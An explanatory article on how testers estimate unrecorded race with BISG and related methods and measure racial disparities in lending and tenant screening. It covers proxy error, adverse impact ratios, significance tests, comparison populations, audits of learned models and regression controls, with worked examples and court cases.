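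Private landlords have no comparable federal duty to report applicants' race, though public housing authorities do report their tenants' race to HUD. Tenant-screening companies work mainly from credit and court files that do not record race. Many companies prefer not to ask about race even where the law allows it. Applicants may distrust the reason for asking, and a company that holds the answers will find it harder to prove that nobody used them in a decision.

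Testers therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed for health research. Meta has used such estimates to check who sees its housing advertisements.

### How BISG works

BISG starts with what a surname reveals about race and then adjusts for where the person lives. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

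P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up the surname in the Census Bureau's list, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who hold it.
2. For each group, find the share of its national population that lives in the applicant's area.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

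Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B. The applicant lives in a census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, that contains 0.02 per cent of group A's national population and 0.005 per cent of group B's. Multiplying each group's surname share by its tract share gives 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 for group A and 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025 for group B. Dividing each product by their total, 0.000125, gives the applicant an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group A and a 20 per cent chance of belonging to group B.

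A common mistake in the second step is to use each group's share of the tract's residents. This counts group size twice, because the surname figures already reflect each group's national size.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another. A variant called BIFSG adds the first name and makes a similar assumption about it.

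The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested BISG on mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race. The sample shrank by 12 per cent, to 190,435 applications, mainly because the surname list omits rare names. When a Black applicant and a non-Black applicant were compared at random, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indians was 68 per cent, where guessing would score 50. BISG also overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20 per cent, probably because census figures describe all adults, and Black adults are under-represented among mortgage applicants.

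### The Ally dispute

The CFPB had already relied on BISG in its case against Ally, which financed car loans through dealers. Ally quoted an interest rate based on the borrower's risk, let the dealer add a markup, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, without admitting the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013).

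Neither Ally nor the CFPB knew any borrower's race, so BISG alone could not show who was entitled to a payment, as Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) pointed out. The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) also doubted that the credit statute allows disparate impact claims, and argued that letting dealers negotiate rates is not a specific policy that a plaintiff can challenge. A study commissioned by the lenders' trade association found significant bias and high error rates when it applied BISG to mortgage data, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014).

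A method can misjudge the race of many individuals and still get a group's average right, so the difficulty of naming victims does not refute the estimated gap. An error in the gap itself would be more serious, because Ally might have paid for harm it did not cause. The trade association's study and later work by the economist Yan Zhang both found that BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018 but left the credit statute unchanged.

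### Cut-offs and weights

The size and direction of the error depend on how the tester uses the probabilities. One option is a cut-off, which treats everyone with, say, at least an 80 per cent chance of being Black as Black. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, that rule would have found only 39 per cent of the applicants who reported being Black. The other option, which the CFPB used, keeps the probabilities as weights. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of being Black then counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant, and the group's approval rate is:

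(sum of probability × outcome) ÷ (sum of probabilities)

where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each method goes wrong. The table adapts its examples. The first neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the second has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. The tester knows only where applicants live. A 50 per cent cut-off labels everyone in the first neighbourhood white and everyone in the second Black. The first two rows use the paper's approval rates, and the third reverses the advantage in the second row.

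| Approval rates | True gap (white minus Black) | Gap with cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood 100%, second 0%, whatever the applicant's race | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| First: white 70%, Black 80%. Second: white 20%, Black 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| First: white 80%, Black 70%. Second: white 30%, Black 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

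The cut-off exaggerates the gap in every row because it compares neighbourhoods rather than races. Black applicants in the richer area count as white, and their approvals raise the white rate. The weights are accurate when applicants of different races in the same area have the same approval rate. If white applicants do better than their Black neighbours, the weights understate the gap, because they divide each neighbourhood's approvals between the races in proportion to population. In the third row, the adverse impact ratio (the Black approval rate divided by the white one) is 0.54, but the cut-off gives 0.30 and the weights give 0.64.

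Chen and colleagues checked this against about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated race from the census tract alone because the public data omit names. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a higher cut-off generally made the error worse. A 90 per cent cut-off left 63 per cent of applicants unclassified. Weights understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, the cut-off could overstate or understate the gap.

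The CFPB had warned that cut-offs could shrink measured gaps. Random mislabelling does shrink them, because it mixes the groups together. In the mortgage data, however, mislabelling was correlated with neighbourhood wealth, which raised the measured gap by more than the mixing reduced it.

If a learned model decided on address alone, weighting applicants by race probabilities estimated from equally detailed addresses would measure its disparity correctly. A model that also uses credit scores will probably approve white applicants more often than their Black neighbours. The weighted test will then probably understate the racial gap in approvals, so any disparity it does find is stronger evidence than its size suggests.

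### Why the data allow a range of answers

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that surnames and addresses cannot determine the exact gap in decisions between racial groups without very strong assumptions. One dataset links surnames and addresses to decisions, and another links them to race, but neither links race to decisions. The paper therefore calculates every gap that is consistent with both datasets.

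In the third row of the table, the tester sees 77 approvals in the first neighbourhood and 23 in the second. The first had 70 white applicants and 30 Black applicants, so between 7 and 30 of its approvals went to Black applicants. In the second, Black applicants received between 0 and 23 approvals. The overall Black approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 53 per cent. The gap between white and Black approval rates could be anywhere from 86 points in favour of white applicants to 6 points in favour of Black applicants.

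If the neighbourhoods were 95 per cent white and 95 per cent Black, the same approvals would limit the gap to between 44 and 64 points, so the method is most informative where segregation is most severe. Names and additional assumptions can narrow the range further. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the tester can report a disparity without defending a particular estimate of its size.

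### What estimated race does to a regression

Auditors often run a regression in addition to comparing group averages. In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed such a test for life insurers, with race estimated by BIFSG. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines what happens when an auditor uses estimated race in the regression as if it were actual race.

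One study used the records of 1.85 million voters in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. All of them had reported their own race. The study assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender, based on a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. It then estimated race with BIFSG and gave each voter the most probable label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74 per cent were Black, but only 65 per cent of Black voters received that label. Most of the other Black voters were labelled white.

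By reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, Xin and colleagues replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then compared the groups formed by estimated race. The gap fell by 36 per cent, to $1.71. The group labelled Black included many white voters, so its average was only $2.08 above the average for voters who reported being white, while some Black voters were labelled white, which raised that group's average by $0.37.

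With the actual premiums, however, estimated race produced a gap of $3.42 a month, which is 29 per cent too high. The table shows the monthly gaps from white voters' premiums, in dollars.

| Group and controls | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no controls | 2.66 | 3.42 |
| Black, controlling for age and gender | 2.55 | 3.26 |
| Black, also controlling for ZIP-code income, poverty and unemployment | 1.74 | 2.27 |
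| Hispanic, no controls | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Asian, no controls | 2.04 | 1.77 |

The reversal for Black voters arose because BIFSG assigned too many people to the locally dominant group, so its errors varied by ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number implied by the statewide share, its overcount of Black voters grew by about 22. Premiums also varied by ZIP code, so the labelling errors were correlated with price. Some of that correlation remained after Xin and colleagues controlled for local income, poverty and unemployment.

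The 29 per cent figure should not be applied to a mortgage audit. Everyone in these data has the same driving record, credit and car, so location explains far more of the price than it would for a real insurer's customers. The study also gave each person a single race label instead of using weights. But it shows that an auditor can't assume that using estimated race makes a regression's estimates conservative.

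Xin and colleagues offer no correction of their own. They recommend treating such regressions as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's reported race and run the test without revealing anyone's race to the company.

### Correcting the estimates

Some corrections improve the race probabilities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman used voter files showing how often each surname occurs in each place. This relaxes the assumption that name and location are unrelated within a race. Other corrections adjust the test instead. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lowers the threshold for calling a variable a proxy.

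A method called BIRDiE, developed by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), corrects the measured disparity by using differences between surnames within the same area. Suppose a tract has equal numbers of applicants with two surnames. People with the first name have a 90 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent approval rate. People with the second have a 10 per cent chance of being Black and a 70 per cent approval rate. Ordinary weights put the racial gap at 16 points. If surname affects approval only through race, the two approval rates must be mixtures of one Black rate and one white rate:

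0.9B + 0.1W = 50 and 0.1B + 0.9W = 70

The solution is a Black rate of 47.5 per cent and a white rate of 72.5 per cent, a gap of 25 points. In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent. Its assumption can fail in housing if a landlord turns people away because of their surnames, since two Black applicants with different names may then get different answers.

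### The problem with addresses in housing

Like most housing models, BISG uses location. In a mixed neighbourhood, an address adds little to what the surname already reveals, so many probabilities stay near the middle. In a segregated neighbourhood, the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, but BISG tends to misclassify people who live where their group is scarce. For example, it is likely to count a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white. Fair housing cases often concern families in this position, including the voucher-holders in *Inclusive Communities*.

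The overlap also makes some tests circular. If a tester uses BISG estimates of race to measure how well a postcode predicts race, the postcode will seem a better proxy than it is, because BISG uses the address to estimate race. Estimating race from surnames alone avoids this but is less accurate, especially for Black applicants. In the CFPB's mortgage data, leaving out the address lowered the correlation between estimated and reported race from 0.70 to 0.40 for Black applicants, but only from 0.81 to 0.78 for Hispanic applicants and from 0.83 to 0.81 for Asian applicants. A tester who suspects that a postcode is a proxy for being Black therefore needs reported race for at least a sample of applicants.

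## Measuring the difference in outcomes

After recording or estimating each applicant's race, a tester compares how the groups fared. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 220 of 400 Black applicants. The approval rates are 70 and 55 per cent, a gap of 15 percentage points. How much weight a court gives that gap depends on the measure the tester reports and on who is included in the comparison.

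### The four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. Here it is 55 ÷ 70, or 0.79. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender narrowly fails this test, as four more Black approvals would raise the Black approval rate to 56 per cent and the ratio to exactly 0.80.

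Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Suppose the lender advertises in Black neighbourhoods, attracts 200 more Black applicants with weaker credit, and approves 60 of them. Its ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.67, even though it has approved 60 more Black applicants.

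The guidelines generally tell agencies not to examine the separate steps of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to treat this policy as a defence. On a state agency's written test, 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates had passed, but the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that those who failed the test could still sue. A landlord who applies a criminal-record filter before a score should therefore measure the difference in outcomes at each step as well as in the final result.

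The Justice Department now considers the guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that they base liability on effects alone and so push employers to hire by race, though it acknowledges that the guidelines were still in effect in June. The federal Office of Personnel Management removed them from its regulations in July. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected the repeal would take effect in January 2027.

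Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. The guidelines never governed housing or credit. Neither the Fair Housing Act nor HUD's 2013 rule sets a numerical threshold, and lenders borrowed the ratio from employment law because it was familiar. Lenders can still calculate it if the guidelines are repealed, but the 0.80 threshold would lose what official backing it has.

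### The standard deviation test

The ratio does not account for how many people applied, so a ratio of 0.79 could easily arise by chance among a handful of applicants. The standard deviation test measures how far a gap exceeds what chance would usually produce if race made no difference.

The Supreme Court endorsed the method in two cases in 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79 per cent of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years, officials summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It repeated the point in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case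 about hiring teachers.

For two approval rates, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the approval rate for everyone together. The lender approved 920 of 1,400 applicants, or 65.7 per cent.
2. Calculate the typical size of a chance gap: √(0.657 × 0.343 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) = 0.0281, or 2.81 percentage points.
3. Divide the actual gap by that figure: 15 ÷ 2.81 = 5.3 standard deviations.

The figure in step 2 is a standard error. Its formula assumes that the tester knows each applicant's race, so it understates the uncertainty if the tester estimates race with BISG.

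If race made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time, and a gap of at least three about 0.3 per cent of the time. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter in the federal courts' reference manual on scientific evidence, Kaye and Stern (2025) warn readers not to conclude from a gap of two standard deviations that there is only a 5 per cent chance that it arose by accident. Several courts, including the Supreme Court, have made that mistake.

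The table compares the lender with one a tenth its size and with a very large one. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data.

| Applicants | Approval rates (white, Black) | AIR | Standard deviations | Interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white, 400 Black | 70%, 55% | 0.79 | 5.3 | 9.4 to 20.6 |
| 100 white, 40 Black | 70%, 55% | 0.79 | 1.7 | −2.8 to 32.8 |
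| 100,000 white, 100,000 Black | 70.0%, 69.4% | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The small lender's gap falls short of two standard deviations, but this does not rule out a real disparity. If the true gap were 15 points, the gap measured in a sample of 140 applicants would reach two standard deviations only about 40% of the time. Kaye and Stern would call such a result inconclusive rather than negative. When numbers are small, the 1978 guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere.

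Chance is an unlikely explanation for the very large lender's gap, but the gap is probably no more than one percentage point.

The adverse impact ratio has a margin of error too. For the original lender, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87, so even 1,400 applications are too few to tell whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.80.

### Whether a disparity must be large as well as significant

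Kaye and Stern advise courts to consider the size of a disparity and its confidence interval instead of relying on statistical significance alone. They give the example of a company that hires 52 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women. With enough applicants, this three-point difference becomes highly significant even though it is no larger.

Some appeals courts have rejected claims because the difference in outcomes, though statistically significant, was too small. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 78 per cent of Black police officers and 90 per cent of white officers passed a written promotion test. The gap was 2.7 standard deviations, but it would have fallen below two if two more Black officers had passed, and the Second Circuit held that the test's effect was too limited. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), an age discrimination case, the employer hired about 50 fewer older workers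 than expected, out of nearly 7,300. The probability of so large a shortfall arising by chance was about 1 in 50,000, but the Tenth Circuit found the shortfall too small to support the claim.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit held that plaintiffs with competent evidence of statistical significance do not also have to prove practical significance at the first step of a disparate impact case. The case concerned a drug test on police officers' hair. About 99 per cent of both Black and white officers passed, so the ratio of the pass rates was close to one, but about 1.3 per cent of Black officers failed, compared with 0.3 per cent of white officers.

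In tenant screening, too, the adverse impact ratio can look harmless when one group is refused far more often than another. Suppose a landlord accepts 98 per cent of white applicants and 95 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.97, but Black applicants are two and a half times as likely to be refused (5 per cent against 2 per cent). If a landlord accepts at least 80 per cent of a protected group, the ratio cannot fall below 0.80, even if the landlord accepts everyone else.

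The odds ratio shows the same disparity whether the tester counts acceptances or refusals. The odds of refusal are 5 to 95 for Black applicants and 2 to 98 for white applicants, so the ratio is about 2.6. Counting acceptances instead inverts the ratio. Kaye and Stern note that an odds ratio may be harder to interpret than a simple difference, so a tester should still report both groups' acceptance and refusal rates and the number of people in each group.

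The First Circuit's approach is safer for screening that most people pass. Requiring a minimum difference in acceptance rates would exclude these cases almost automatically, and a family can lose its home if it is refused. The First Circuit's approach works less well for a lender with hundreds of thousands of applicants, because nearly any gap would be enough to move the case to its next step.

### Measures for scores and prices

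Many models produce a score or a price instead of a decision. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two groups' average scores or prices, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual values spread around their average. Suppose Black borrowers pay an average mortgage rate of 6.9 per cent and white borrowers pay 6.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The SMD is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. Unlike the result of the standard deviation test, the SMD does not grow simply because more people apply.

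*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) says the standardized mean difference (SMD) has precedent in credit. Lenders choose their own thresholds for it. The SMD lets a tester compare models that use different scales, but it can obscure the cost to borrowers. On a $300,000 mortgage, a rate that is 0.1 percentage points higher costs about $300 more in the first year. If the lender's rates varied twice as widely, the SMD would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but the extra cost would still be about $300. A report on prices should therefore include the gap in dollars.

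A marginal effect is the difference in the predicted chance of approval associated with belonging to one group instead of another. Testers usually calculate it from a regression. If the regression includes no other variables, the marginal effect for the example lender is the raw gap, minus 15 percentage points for Black applicants. A conditional marginal effect holds other factors constant, such as income and existing debt. If it were minus 6 points, Black applicants would be 6 percentage points less likely to be approved than white applicants with the same recorded income and debt. According to Kumar and colleagues, federal agencies have regarded this type of evidence as more appropriate than raw approval rates because it takes creditworthiness into account.

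### Choosing the comparison population

Each of these measures compares two groups, and the parties in housing cases often argue about who belongs in the comparison. In *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988), a Long Island town confined private apartment buildings to an urban renewal area where many minority residents lived, and refused to rezone land for a subsidised project in a white neighbourhood. The trial judge found no discriminatory effect because most of the low-income residents whom the refusal harmed were white (about 22,000, compared with about 3,700 minority residents).

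The Second Circuit held that the trial judge should have compared proportions, not absolute numbers. About 28 per cent of the town's minority residents had incomes that low, compared with 11 per cent of its white residents. Comparing absolute numbers would make it almost impossible to prove an effect on a small minority, since a rule can exclude every member of a small group and still exclude more people from a large one.

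*Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park*, the Virginia case about proof of immigration status, shows how plaintiffs can prove an effect without applicant data. The plaintiffs estimated that, statewide, the park's rule would exclude Latino people ten times as often as everyone else (36.4 against 3.6 per cent). The ratio of the shares who could comply is 0.66. These figures rest on the assumption that people who want to live in the park resemble the state's population, which may be wrong. However, they include families who saw the rule and never applied, who would be missing from the park's own records.

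Some models have built-in document requirements. If a screening system rejects anyone without a Social Security number or an established credit file before calculating a score, a test that covers only scored applicants will miss those rejections.

In *Hazelwood*, the size of the disparity depended on the area used for comparison. The suburban school district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. In St Louis and its suburbs together, 15.4 per cent of teachers were Black, so the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers if its hiring had matched the area. The shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which area was relevant. A mortgage lender on the edge of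 a large city could face the same dispute over whether to include the city.

Courts often prefer to compare outcomes among qualified people. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this contrast did not establish a disparate impact because it did not show who was qualified for the better jobs or had applied for them. Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts generally expect credit plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants. This comparison becomes circular if the definition of "qualified" includes the criterion under challenge. For example, a plaintiff who argues that a credit score is a poor test of tenants cannot be limited to comparing applicants whose scores were high enough.

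Combining different kinds of applicants can also create a gap. Kaye and Stern imagine a university that admits 44 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. Its engineering college admits half of each sex and its business college a quarter of each, but most of the women apply to the business college. A lender with a lenient loan product and a strict one could produce the same pattern, and comparing applicants within each product would remove the gap. If the lender's staff had steered Black applicants towards the strict product, however, only the combined figure would show the harm.

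Courts have accepted national figures where there was little reason to expect local people to differ. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), national data showed that Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards would exclude about 41 per cent of women and under 1 per cent of men. The Supreme Court did not require figures for actual applicants, partly because people who knew they were too short or light might not have applied. Criminal records and credit histories vary much more from place to place than height does. In the case over CoreLogic's screening report on Carmen Arroyo's son, general statistics on criminal records did not persuade the trial court that the company had caused a disparity.

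Counting people who didn't apply because a rule deterred them can change the result substantially. Suppose the example lender advertises a minimum credit score, and 200 Black and 100 white borrowers decide not to apply because of it. If the tester counts them as refusals, the Black approval rate falls from 55 to 37 per cent, the white rate falls from 70 to 64 per cent, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.58. Those 300 people don't appear in any lender's files, so the tester would have to estimate their number from a survey or local credit data.

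| Comparison population | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Complete records exist and the rule is not widely known | Omits people who were deterred; recruiting can change the pool |
| Qualified applicants | The parties agree on some requirements | The disputed criterion may enter the definition |
| Local residents | The practice affects who can live in an area, or no applicant data exist | Many residents would never apply |
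| National population | The trait varies little from place to place | May not describe the local market |
| Applicants plus people deterred | The landlord or lender publicises its rule | The number deterred is an estimate |

### What changes with a learned model

A learned model usually produces a score, and a landlord or lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Changing the cut-off can change the adverse impact ratio even if the model stays the same. Suppose scores are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 100, and average 600 for white applicants and 550 for Black applicants. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.5 wherever the cut-off falls.

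| Cut-off | White approval rate | Black approval rate | AIR | Black refusal rate ÷ white refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 472 | 90% | 78% | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| 548 | 70% | 51% | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 684 | 20% | 9% | 0.45 | 1.1 |

A lender could satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering its cut-off from 548 to 472, although the same change would raise the ratio of refusals from 1.6 to 2.2. A tenant-screening company sells one score to many landlords, and each can set its own cut-off, so no single ratio describes the product. The company would need to test every cut-off they use. A tester can add a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, such as the SMD, but the cut-off still determines which applicants are refused.

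Statistical significance also means something different for a model than for a loan officer. A loan officer might decide similar cases differently on different days, but a fixed model gives the same file the same answer every time, so chance enters mainly through who happened to apply. Kaye and Stern explain that when the data are not a random sample, significance calculations rest on an analogy with random sampling. The confidence interval then indicates how much the gap might change with another set of similar applicants. A developer can also run a model on millions of old files. With that many files, almost any gap will exceed two standard deviations, so the size of the gap is more useful evidence than its statistical significance.

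Lenders may retrain a model several times a year, and a test of one version does not show how the next will behave. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) checked several models for differences between men and women in a database of retail borrowers, using formal significance tests instead of fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule. The tests detected unfairness when the models used gender as an input. Without gender, most models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. The results also depended heavily on the settings that control how a model learns, which developers normally adjust for accuracy. A team could therefore introduce a disparity by changing these settings, even with the same data and inputs. A model that passes such a test may still have a disparity too small for the sample to reveal.

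Automated testing makes it easy to check many subgroups, such as older Hispanic women or young Black men. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and no real differences exist, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear significant. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, this raises the difference required for significance from about two standard deviations to about three, which makes real disparities in small groups harder to detect. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an expert found significant disparities in three of five overlapping groups of older workers. The Third Circuit held that the rules of evidence did not require the expert to use a particular strict correction.

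Kaye and Stern say that there is no general solution to the problem of multiple comparisons and that researchers should disclose how many they made. When testing a model, a tester can also look for disparities in one batch of applications and then check whether the suspicious disparities recur in a new batch. The four-fifths rule adds a difficulty because it uses the group with the highest approval rate as its benchmark. If a subgroup of ten people happens to have ten approvals, every group with an approval rate below 80 per cent will fail. Testers can avoid this by comparing every group with the same large group.

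A developer can test a learned model before it affects anyone by running it on past applications and comparing the approval rates or prices it would have produced across groups. This does not require knowing who repaid, so the test can include applicants the lender refused. It omits people who never applied, and a new model or advertising campaign may attract different applicants, so the lender has to repeat the measurement after launch.

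## Adjusting for legitimate factors

The lender that approved 70 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants may have applied the same rule to everyone. If its Black applicants had more debt, a limit on debt could have produced some or all of the 15-point gap. Plaintiffs and lenders therefore usually argue about how much of a gap remains once an analyst compares applicants with similar finances. That remainder depends on which differences the analyst treats as legitimate, and a poor choice can hide discrimination or falsely indicate it.

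### The Boston study

Mortgage data released in October 1991 showed that lenders had refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out factors they considered, such as credit history and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. To test this objection, Munnell, Browne and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (*Mortgage Lending in Boston*, 1992) asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information about each application. They sought the files of every Black and Hispanic applicant in the area and of 3,300 randomly chosen white applicants. In the final sample of 3,062 applications, lenders had refused 28 per cent of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of the white applicants.

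The analysis used logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no decisions:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + cR + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

Here p is the probability of refusal, and R is 1 for a Black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. Each X is a control, such as the ratio of debt payments to income, credit history or type of property. The race coefficient c measures how the chance of refusal differs between applicants of different races who have the same value for every control. If c is zero, race adds nothing to the prediction once the controls are in the equation.

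Munnell and colleagues estimated c at 0.68, which means that being Black or Hispanic roughly doubled the odds of refusal (e^0.68 is 1.97). Black and Hispanic applicants with the same finances and properties as the white applicants would have been refused 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the white applicants. Adding the controls reduced the ratio between the groups' refusal rates from 2.7 to about 1.6.

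The remaining gap seemed to come from loan officers' discretion. Lenders approved 97 per cent of minority applicants with unblemished records, but more than 80 per cent of applicants of all races had some flaw. Officers could excuse a flaw by citing a large down payment, for example, and they seemed more willing to do so for white applicants.

Critics said the study had omitted variables, used the wrong equation, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Munnell and colleagues had already asked lenders and bank examiners which factors they considered, and no reviewer had named another economic factor to include. James Carr and Isaac Megbolugbe, economists at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, cleaned the data in 1993 and still found an effect of race. Browne later co-wrote a detailed rebuttal, which reported that the effect remained after changes that addressed some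 of the strongest critics' concerns.

Controlling for whether the lender thought the applicant's credit history met its guidelines did shrink the effect considerably. But lenders gave that opinion in the survey, after they had made their decisions, so it may partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain. In *The Color of Credit* (2002), the economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger reviewed the dispute and concluded that neither data errors nor omitted variables explained the result away. They could not rule out that lenders had different underwriting standards, some of them justified, and that minority applicants tended to go to the stricter lenders. The Boston study is therefore strong evidence of an unexplained gap across the city's lenders, but it does not prove that any particular lender discriminated.

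### From research to enforcement

The Justice Department had just used the same method against a single lender. After a 1988 newspaper series on the scarcity of mortgages in Atlanta's Black neighbourhoods, it investigated Decatur Federal, a large savings and loan association in the city. Its statisticians fitted a regression to data from the lender's files and found that race affected decisions even after they controlled for applicants' finances. Investigators then read individual files to find Black applicants whom the lender had refused while approving similar white applicants. Decatur Federal settled in September 1992, agreeing to pay $1 million to 48 people, so no court ruled on the regression.

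The department also alleged that Decatur Federal had avoided seeking business in Black neighbourhoods. A regression on applications could not have detected this, because people a lender never approaches are less likely to apply.

Regression then became routine in lending cases. In a later class action against Wells Fargo, for example, controls reduced the measured gap in annual borrowing costs between Black and white borrowers from 0.67 to 0.10 percentage points, according to *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation* (2017).

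Bank examiners use a simpler version of the comparison. Under the interagency procedures that federal regulators issued in 2009, an examiner looks for pairs of files in which the bank refused a minority applicant but approved a white applicant with equal or worse qualifications. At larger banks, examiners may also use regression. Munnell and colleagues had warned that reading files alone would uncover only flagrant abuses. Most files contain a flaw that could justify a refusal, and few banks have enough minority applicants for a pattern to emerge.

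Examiners had three ways to establish discrimination: open statements of a discriminatory policy, comparisons of how a bank treated similar applicants, and disparate impact. Several federal regulators have since dropped disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, did so in July 2025, and its examiners may no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of that risk, according to Orrick's *OCC removes reference to disparate impact for examiners* (2025). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed in August, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDIC Updates Consumer Compliance Examination Manual to Eliminate Disparate Impact Analysis* (2025). The credit union regulator did the same in September, according to a letter to the three agencies on the Senate Banking Committee's website. In August 2026 the Federal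 Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

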